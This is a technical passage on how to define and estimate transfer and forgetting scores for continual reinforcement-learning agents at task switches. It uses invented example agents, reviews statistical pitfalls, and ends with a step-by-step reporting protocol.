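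Block lengths vary between studies. Continual World trained its agents for 1 million steps on each Meta-World task, and Ahn and colleagues trained theirs for 3 million. Transfer scores from two such studies therefore cover different stretches of the learning curve, even if everything else matches.

A theoretical result from July 2026 describes when this kind of reversal happens. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compare two ways of learning a sequence of tasks. A joint learner trains on a mixture of data from every task so far. A resetting learner starts again with a new network at each switch and uses only the current task's data. They split the joint learner's advantage, averaged over a task, into two parts:

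transfer efficiency = (transient error of the resetting learner − transient error of the joint learner) − instability

Transient error is the average amount by which a learner falls short of its own final level during the task. Instability is the gap between the two final levels, and it is positive if the joint learner ends up worse. As tasks get longer, the transient errors shrink towards zero because the learners spend most of their time at their final levels. The instability stays the same. If it is positive, transfer must eventually turn negative, and the break-even length is

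critical duration = (total shortfall of the resetting learner − total shortfall of the joint learner) / instability

The same arithmetic applies to X and the baseline, because it works for any two curves that level off. The baseline's shortfall from 0.8 adds up to 0.32, X's shortfall from 0.6 adds up to 0.10, and their final levels differ by 0.2. The critical duration is (0.32 − 0.10)/0.2 = 1.1, as in the example. Y ends at the same level as the baseline, so it has no critical duration. Its total advantage stays at 0.16, so its average advantage shrinks as the block gets longer.

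When earlier experience lowers the learner's final level, transfer is therefore positive only if the task is short enough. Otherwise, a longer task dilutes the benefit but never reverses it. Lanzillota and colleagues saw this dilution when training image classifiers on photographs from successive years. Joint training raised average accuracy by 0.216 with 3,000 training steps per task and by 0.10 with 12,000, at which point the two learners' final accuracies were almost identical. On ten Meta-World robot tasks, joint training had an average success rate of 0.274, compared with 0.514 for resetting. Transfer was already negative at the shortest task length they tried, both there and on a sequence of five unrelated image sets. Transfer did not change sign as tasks got longer on any of the three benchmarks, although the robot and mixed-image results match what the theory predicts for tasks longer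 than the critical duration.

The theory concerns joint training, while most of the agents in earlier sections were fine-tuned. Under the theory's assumptions, an agent that keeps its old weights but trains only on new data should end at the same level as one that resets, like Y. Fine-tuned reinforcement-learning agents often don't, and those trained by Abbas and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues finished well below new agents, as X does.

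Task length also affects how many past tasks are worth training on. Lanzillota and colleagues simulated tasks that drift at random and calculated how many recent tasks a learner should train on for the best average performance. The best number was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten steps and 2 when it lasted a hundred. When each task lasted a thousand steps, it was best to train on only the current one.

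### Adding the old task

None of these scores measures how well the agents still perform the old task. Suppose training on the new task lowers X's success rate on the old one from 0.9 to 0.8, and Y's from 0.9 to 0.1. Forgetting is then 0.1 for X and 0.8 for Y. X now leads on jumpstart and forgetting, and Y leads on area-based transfer, the final difference and the two higher thresholds. Averaging the final success rates over both tasks gives 0.70 for X and 0.45 for Y, but a simple average is appropriate only if the two tasks matter equally.

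How often will the old task come back? If it makes up a share w of the agent's later work, the expected success rates are

X: 0.8w + 0.6(1 − w)

Y: 0.1w + 0.8(1 − w)

These are equal when w is 2/9, or about 22%. X is the better agent to deploy if the old task makes up more of the work than that, and Y is better if it makes up less. No formula for transfer or forgetting contains w, so it has to come from knowledge of the job.

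The ranking also changes if we save a copy of each agent before the switch, as Gaya and colleagues did for one of their comparison methods. The copies still succeed at the old task 90% of the time, so the average over the two tasks becomes 0.75 for X and 0.85 for Y, and Y's severe forgetting no longer lowers its average. This works only if the system is told which task it faces, and it needs more memory with every task.

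When there are several old tasks, researchers also have to decide whether gains on one can cancel losses on another. Pan and colleagues set a task's forgetting to zero if the agent improved on it, then average over the old tasks. An agent that loses 0.3 on one old task and gains 0.3 on another has an average forgetting of 0.15 by this rule, and 0 if gains can cancel losses. They also report the average with cancelling allowed, but reverse its sign and call it backward transfer.

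If the old task returned for another block, X would start it at 0.8 and Y at 0.1, so their difference in forgetting would also be a difference in jumpstart. Poole and colleagues apply the same formula to every pair of tasks, and on the old task it gives −1.1 for X and −8.9 for Y.

### Which definition answers which question

| Definition | Question it answers | Comparison it needs | What it misses |
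|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart, or zero-shot forward transfer | How much better is the agent at the new task before training on it? | An agent without the earlier experience | All learning after the switch |
| Ratio or contrast of two early tests | How did the previous block change the score on a task still to come? | The agent's own earlier test | Learning after the switch, and the size of a gain that starts from zero |
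| Area-based forward transfer | How much of the possible improvement on a new agent did it achieve during the block? | A from-scratch learning curve of the same length | Whether the advantage came early or late |
| Transfer ratio | How much more reward did it collect than a new agent, in proportion? | A from-scratch learning curve of the same length | The same, and it changes if every reward shifts by a constant |
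| Average success over the block | How well did the agent perform while it was learning? | None | Whether earlier experience helped |
| Final difference | Does it end up better than a new agent? | A new agent's result after the same training | How quickly it got there |
| Gain during the block | How much did it improve? | Its own test at the switch | Whether a new agent would have improved as much |
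| Time to threshold | How soon is it good enough to use? | A fixed level, and a new agent's time to reach it | Everything that happens after the agent gets there |
| Forgetting | How much of an old skill has it lost? | Its own earlier result on the old task | Skills it never learned, and progress on the new task |

A robot that must work as soon as its task changes needs a good jumpstart, so X would suit it better. The final difference matters more for a robot that can practise overnight before going back to work. If each failed attempt during practice breaks something, the area between the curves is the most relevant measure, as long as the block in the experiment is about as long as the practice will be.

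### What the surveys treat as standard

Two surveys from 2025 disagree about which definition is standard. One, by Pan and colleagues, treats area-based forward transfer as the normal definition in the field's benchmarks. It regards zero-shot scores and before-and-after differences as useful diagnostics, but says researchers should not conflate them with the area-based score. Yet it cites CORA among the benchmarks that use the area-based score and, a few lines later, as an example of zero-shot transfer, which is what CORA measures. Its comparison of seven benchmarks lists "FT" as a score for five of them without noting that the formulas differ.

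The survey also averages forward transfer from the second task onwards, whereas Continual World includes the first. In a sequence of only the old task and the new one, X and Y would average 0.04 and 0.31 under the survey's rule. If both scored zero on the first task, Continual World's rule would give 0.02 and 0.15. The difference is much smaller over ten tasks.

In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) list different common scores for different environments. Their table gives CORA's before-and-after difference for environments without robots and Continual World's area-based score for robots. They attribute the split to robots usually having predefined goals that they either achieve or don't. Researchers using this table would rank X first if the two agents were playing a video game and Y first if they were controlling a robot arm.

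The area-based formula in that table also has the agent and the baseline the wrong way round:

(baseline area − agent area) / (1 − agent area)

This gives −0.04 for X and −0.44 for Y, so the agent that transfers more gets the lower score. The formula is probably a mistake, since the survey attributes its notation for robots to Continual World, but using the formula in code would rank agents in roughly reverse order. Zuffer and colleagues also propose a score for agents that reuse skills, which divides the gain by performance with transfer and would turn Y's advantage of 0.16 into 25%.

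Of the two, Pan and colleagues have the better case for a default. The area-based score is the only one in the table above that rewards both a good start and fast learning while comparing the agent with one trained from scratch on a bounded scale. But it requires a full set of from-scratch runs and is hard to interpret without the block length. It also can't replace the other scores, because a value of 0.04 could come from X, which starts well and ends badly, or from an agent that is slightly better than the baseline throughout.

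Baker and colleagues found early in the DARPA programme that no single score would be enough. They required a lifelong learner to retain what it learns, transfer it between tasks and keep learning with limited resources, and they argued that a system can do one of these without the others. The programme's own scores for X and Y illustrate this. On the 1-to-101 range, X easily passes the forward transfer test with a ratio of 41, while Y fails because its ratio is exactly 1. On sample efficiency, where the passing mark is also 1, X fails with 0.6 and Y passes with 2. Both fail on performance maintenance, X with −10 and Y with −80.

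Reporting several scores is most useful when they can lead to different conclusions. Area-based transfer and the transfer ratio nearly always lead to the same conclusion about a single task, so reporting both adds little. Jumpstart, area-based transfer, the final difference and forgetting would together be enough to distinguish X from Y and both from the baseline. Zuffer and colleagues add that plots of the learning curves can convey more than the numbers. Readers can also calculate any score a paper left out if they have the agent's and the baseline's curves on the new task and the agent's curve on the old one.

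## Estimating the scores around a switch

Agents X and Y had exact scores because their learning curves were invented. A real learning curve consists of noisy test results and differs from one run to the next. Researchers have to choose when to test, how much to smooth and how many runs to average, and any of these choices can change a score by more than the effect being measured.

### Test episodes

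Suppose an agent's true success rate is p. If researchers measure it over n separate episodes, the standard error, or typical size of the mistake, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 10 episodes and a true success rate near 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.16. Jumpstart and forgetting are each a difference between two such measurements, so their standard error is 0.22. With 100 episodes, these standard errors fall to 0.05 and 0.07. Ten episodes are enough to detect the complete loss of a skill, but not to distinguish a jumpstart of 0.1 from zero.

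Continual World and CORA both use 10 episodes per test. The resulting sampling noise affects area-based forward transfer less than jumpstart. A Continual World block contains 50 tests, so the area under the curve averages 500 episodes, and its standard error from episode sampling is at most 0.022.

Noise in the test scores distorts time to threshold most, because one lucky test is enough to reach the threshold. An agent stuck at a success rate of 0.6 has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least seven of 10 test episodes, which would meet a threshold of 0.7. Over five such tests, it has a 91% chance of doing so at least once, so the results would probably show it reaching the threshold even though its true success rate never did. With 100 episodes per test, the chance in any one test is about 2.5%. Requiring several passes in a row also makes a false result less likely.

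### The first test after the switch

Jumpstart measures performance before any training on the new task, but the first test may come later. A tenth of the way into the block, X succeeds 42% of the time and a new agent 10%, so if the first test came then, X's jumpstart would appear to be 0.32 instead of 0.40. Y has already reached 20% by that point, so its jumpstart would appear to be 0.10 instead of 0. The late test mixes learning speed into the score and reduces the apparent difference between the two agents from 0.40 to 0.22.

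CORA's Procgen tests are 5% of a block apart. If the first test came that long after the switch, it would give a jumpstart of 0.36 for X and 0.05 for Y. That error is tolerable, but it would be larger for an agent that learns faster than Y. Researchers can avoid it by pausing training at the switch and testing the agent on both tasks before the first update. This test measures both the jumpstart and the starting level for forgetting, so it is worth running for many more episodes than the other tests.

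### Smoothing across the switch

Researchers often smooth a learning curve with a moving average, which replaces each result with the average of its neighbours. Near a switch, this average mixes results from before and after the switch. Powers and colleagues smooth CORA's test results before calculating any score, and the length of their averaging window relative to the block varies a great deal. The MiniHack block length in the table is estimated from their plots, where 30 blocks cover somewhat more than 260 million steps.

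| | Steps between tests | Tests in window | Steps in window | Steps in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 250,000 | 20 | 5 million | 50 million |
| CHORES | 50,000 | 5 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Procgen | 250,000 | 20 | 5 million | 5 million |
| MiniHack | 1 million | 20 | 20 million | about 10 million |

The averaging window covers a tenth of a block on Atari, which is harmless, but a whole block on Procgen. If the window covers only the steps before each point, the "return at the end of a block" on Procgen is the average return during the block.

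Suppose an agent's return on task A rises steadily from 0 to 10 while it trains on A, falls steadily back to 0 while it trains on B, and stays at 0 while it trains on C. The true loss is 10 points during B and none during C. The average returns on A over the three blocks are 5, 5 and 0, so the smoothed results show no loss during B and a loss of 5 during C, which is half the true loss and attributed to the wrong task.

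Powers and colleagues call it a rolling window without specifying whether it covers only earlier measurements or extends equally in both directions. With a centred window, the last measurement before a task's own block would include the first half of that block, so zero-shot transfer would include training on the new task. A centred window seems unlikely, because IMPALA's score of −4.2 from Dodgeball to Ninja would be hard to get if half of the window came from training on Ninja. But CORA's Procgen and MiniHack scores are best read as averages over long stretches, and they attribute gains and losses to particular tasks less precisely than the formulas suggest.

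Smoothing is fine for a plot if the window restarts at each switch. When calculating scores around a switch, it is better to reduce noise by running more episodes at the switch itself, because smoothing mixes in data from other times.

### Training returns and separate tests

Some papers plot the rewards an agent earns while it trains instead of running separate tests. These rewards require no extra data collection, and they are the right measure of what a deployed agent earned while it adapted. But they include the effects of exploration, and the amount of exploration often changes at the switch.

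Lawlor and Brown (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested agents on tasks where the goal moved to a new place and then back. In one of their two environments, they reset exploration each time the goal moved, for both their own method and the standard algorithms. An agent that returns to mostly random actions gets little reward at first even if it already knows the new task, so its training returns would understate its jumpstart.

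Separate tests can also give misleading scores. CORA's agents generally act deterministically in tests but sample actions from the network's probabilities during training. Powers and colleagues encourage future methods to use the same policy for both. Progress and Compress is tested using its second network, which is updated only in the latter half of each block, so its test curve is flat for the first half however much the first network has learned. Its time to threshold is therefore at least half a block for any score it hadn't reached before training.

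### Variation between runs

Extra test episodes reduce the error in measuring one trained agent, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, around an average of 0.5. With five runs of 10 test episodes each, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.11. Using 100 episodes per run reduces it to 0.09, while using ten runs of 10 episodes reduces it to 0.08. But runs take far more compute than test episodes, so researchers tend to use few.

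In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see how much a typical paper's results could vary by luck. Most papers use 3 to 10 runs, but they found that 50 to 100 would be needed for the median score across games, a common summary. Even with 100 runs on each side, the medians from two different sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

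They recommend reporting bootstrap intervals instead of single numbers. For a transfer score, this means drawing a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, doing the same for the from-scratch baseline, and calculating the score from the two new sets. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Because the baseline's runs are redrawn too, the interval includes the baseline's uncertainty.

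Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately for each game, which works when every game has its own training runs. In a sequence of tasks, one run provides the scores for all of them, and a run that goes badly on one task may go badly on the next, so the bootstrap should draw whole runs. Powers and colleagues make a similar correction by averaging each run's scores before calculating the spread. However, the formula in their appendix for the standard errors of row and column averages divides by the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number of runs. If their software uses this formula, the standard errors are 1.8 times too large on Procgen and 18% too small on MiniHack.

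The bootstrap does not make up for having very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default but notes that it generally needs more data to give tight intervals. The paper suggests Student's t intervals where the distribution of scores allows them.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median and resists outliers. For transfer, though, the outliers may be important. If an agent learns eight tasks slightly faster than a new agent and fails completely on two, the interquartile mean would exclude both failures. A paper that uses it should therefore also list the score for each task.

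The shaded bands on published curves also need checking. Lawlor and Brown's bands show one standard deviation over five runs, which measures how much the runs differ. CORA's bands show the standard error of the average, which for five runs is less than half the standard deviation, so bands of equal width in the two papers mean different things. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) highlights the best of six runs in one plot and the average in another. If scores are normally distributed, the best of six is typically about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so highlighting it favours algorithms whose results vary more between runs.

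Hamed and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms can reverse when time is measured by the clock instead of in environment steps. SAC generally needed fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often reached a competitive level in less wall-clock time because it could run many simulations in parallel. Time to threshold should therefore be reported with its unit and a rule for runs that never reach the threshold. Averaging only the successful runs could make an algorithm that often fails look fast. To avoid this, a study can report the share of runs that reached the threshold and the median time across all runs, counting failures as longer than the block.

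Some effects will appear by chance in a paper with many comparisons. Continual World's transfer matrix has 100 entries, so even if no task helped another, about five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which would use 99.95% intervals for 100 comparisons. These intervals are much wider, and few experiments have enough runs to make them useful.

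### Baselines, ratios and task orders

When researchers reuse one set of from-scratch runs for every method, as in Continual World, any error in the baseline affects every method's score. Suppose the baseline's average success is 0.52 instead of 0.48 by chance. Area-based forward transfer then falls from 0.04 to −0.04 for X and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Y. Y still scores higher than X, but X now appears to have negative transfer. A shared baseline is therefore safer for ranking methods than for deciding whether any of them transfers at all.

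Some researchers instead pair each agent's run with a baseline run that uses the same seed. Pairing reduces noise in the comparison only if the two results are positively correlated. Two agents that start from the same random weights but train on different data soon diverge, so pairing may reduce the noise only slightly.

Pairing runs can also make ratios worse. Suppose two baseline runs earn total rewards of 10 and 190, and the agent earns 100 both times. Averaging the totals first gives a ratio of 100/100 = 1, which means no transfer. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 0.53, gives 5.3. Averaging the areas over runs and then dividing once is safer. Even then, a small denominator magnifies errors. If an agent averages 0.85 on an easy task and the baseline's true average is 0.90, area-based transfer is −0.5. Estimating the baseline at 0.88 gives −0.25, and estimating it at 0.92 gives −0.88.

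Scores also vary with task order, and running more seeds on the same order doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose the average score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between orders and another 0.1 between runs of the same order. Twenty runs of one order give a standard error of 0.10 for the average over all orders, while twenty orders with one run each reduce it to 0.03. Baker and colleagues gave each run in the DARPA programme its own order for this reason. A single order is enough only when the question is about that order, as when a factory knows which job comes next.

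### Settings tuned on the whole sequence

Designers choose an agent's settings, such as the learning rate and replay buffer size, by trial and error. In research on task switches, they usually run the whole sequence of tasks with many settings and report the best. The chosen settings therefore reflect switches that the agent is not supposed to have met yet.

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter rule. Researchers may tune an agent only on the first k per cent of its lifetime, and must then keep those settings fixed when they run it for the whole lifetime. In one test, a SAC agent controlled a four-legged robot for 1 million steps, and the task changed from walking to running halfway through. With settings tuned on 1% of the experiment, while the task was still walking, the agent learned to walk faster than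 with the usual settings. Its performance dropped at the switch, and it learned almost nothing about running.

Settings that look best early on may do worst later. In one experiment, an agent played a simple game of catching falling objects, and two parts of its input swapped places every 10,000 steps. Tuning on 1% of the 10 million steps selected a learning rate ten times higher than tuning on all of them, and performance collapsed after the tuning period. Performance improved as the researchers tuned on a larger share of the steps.

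Including a change in the tuning period was not enough either. In Jelly Bean World, an endless grid where the rewards for some items alternate between −1 and +2, Mesbahi and colleagues tuned on 20% of the run so the agent would see both versions once. The tuned agent did better at first than an agent with the comparison settings, but worse over the full run. Several remedies for lost plasticity did surprisingly well under this tuning rule, which makes it a useful test of which methods depend on careful tuning.

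The one per cent rule is closer to an unplanned switch than the usual practice, though the limit is severe, and a robot maker could test many switches in simulation before selling anything. Scores from an agent tuned on the whole sequence are better read as showing what the method can do when its designers know which changes are coming.

### Changes without a clear switch

An unannounced switch is a problem for scoring only if the researchers don't know about it either. In a simulation, they can hide the switch from the agent and still test the agent at the right moment. Gradual change is harder to score because there is no single moment at which to measure jumpstart. If a motor weakens a little every day, a from-scratch baseline would also need a new agent for every day. The forgetting score becomes meaningless too, because the old motor never returns and the agent has no reason to remember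 it.

One response is to look for switches in the data with a change-point detector, which compares recent observations or rewards with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. SRI's StarCraft system in the DARPA programme used a detector based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. Average performance maintenance in the condensed scenario rose from −5.68 to −0.53 when an alarm, instead of a fixed schedule, triggered the system's memory consolidation phase. Baker and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the standard errors are 2.13 and 4.49, so it could easily be chance.

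Detectors are slow when changes are small. Suppose a detector averages the success rate over the last 50 episodes and raises an alarm when the average falls 0.2 below its old level of 0.9. If the true rate drops to 0.4, the alarm comes after about 20 episodes. A drop to 0.7 takes about 50 episodes to detect, and a drop to 0.75 would trigger the alarm only by chance. A jumpstart measured from the alarm has the same fault as one measured from a late first test. A detector based on rewards also responds to changes in the agent, not only in the environment, so it can raise a false alarm when training becomes unstable and miss a real change that the agent handles perfectly.

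Another option is to average the reward over the agent's whole lifetime instead of scoring it around a switch. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for environments that can change at any step without the agent knowing, such as one where a car's engine gradually loses power. Its method steadily pulls the agent's return estimates for randomly chosen states towards a neutral value, so that outdated estimates fade. The method raised the average return of the algorithms it was added to in all six environments, although plain PPO, which keeps no old data, had the highest average in three of them.

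Average reward needs no baseline, test episodes or definition of a task. But it can't show whether an agent adapted slowly or started badly, and it falls when the environment gets harder, even if the agent does everything right. For example, a weaker engine lowers the best possible return. Störck and colleagues include agents that stop learning, and the gap between these and the learning agents shows how much adaptation improved the reward. Their plots are harder to read around a change, because most changes happen at different times in different runs, and averaging the curves turns sudden drops into gradual ones. The Gaussian smoothing they apply can also make a drop seem to begin before the environment changed.

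Dynamic regret corrects for difficulty by comparing the agent with the best policy at each moment:

dynamic regret = sum over episodes k of (V*ₖ − Vₖ)

Here V*ₖ is the expected return of the best policy for the environment in episode k, and Vₖ is the agent's expected return. If the engine weakens, V*ₖ falls too, so the agent isn't penalized for a drop in return that no policy could avoid.

When perfect success is possible, area-based forward transfer is the share of the baseline's dynamic regret that earlier experience removes. Average regret over a block is then 1 minus the average success rate, which gives 0.52 for the baseline, 0.50 for X and 0.36 for Y. Forward transfer is therefore 1 − 0.50/0.52 = 0.04 for X and 1 − 0.36/0.52 = 0.31 for Y, the same scores as before. If the best policy could succeed only 80% of the time, the regrets would be 0.32, 0.30 and 0.16, and the share removed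 would be 0.06 for X and 0.50 for Y.

Dynamic regret is hard to measure accurately because it requires knowing the best policy for each version of the environment. Researchers can calculate that policy for small problems, but for most simulated robots they would have to train an expert on every version. If an expert falls short of the best policy, the measured regret is too small, or even negative. Some regret is also unavoidable, because no agent can respond to a change before it has evidence of one. Researchers can use dynamic regret to rank agents in the same changing environment, but not to determine how close an agent came to the best possible learner.

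### A reporting protocol

For an abrupt switch whose timing the researchers know, the following steps would let readers calculate most of the scores themselves.

1. Describe the switch: what changes, when, whether the agent knows, and what the researchers reset (the replay buffer, the output layer or the exploration rate).
2. Write out the formula for each score, with the block length, the zero point and the maximum used in any denominator.
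3. Tune the settings on separate runs or an early part of the sequence, and give the from-scratch baseline the same tuning effort. State how much of the sequence the tuning covered.
4. Pause at the switch and test the agent on the old and new tasks before any further training, with at least 100 episodes each. Test an untrained network on the new task in the same way.
5. Test at regular intervals during the block, and repeat the large test at the end. Use the same schedule for from-scratch agents that train on the new task for just as long. If possible, add an agent that stays on the old task, to reveal declines that have nothing to do with the switch.
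6. Run as many seeds as the budget allows, and spread them over several task orders unless only one order matters. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum, though small effects will need more.
7. Calculate scores from unsmoothed tests. Average the areas over runs before dividing, and bootstrap whole runs, including the baseline's, to get an interval for each score and for the difference between methods.
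8. Report jumpstart, area-based forward transfer, the final difference and forgetting together with the success rates or returns behind them. For time to threshold, add the unit and the share of runs that reached it.
9. Publish the test results of every run, including the runs that failed.

If the environment changes gradually, steps 4 and 8 don't apply as written. Researchers can instead plot the changing quantity, such as engine power, beneath the agent's reward, and report the agent's average lifetime reward next to a frozen agent's. If they can train experts for several stages of the change, they can also report dynamic regret at those stages.
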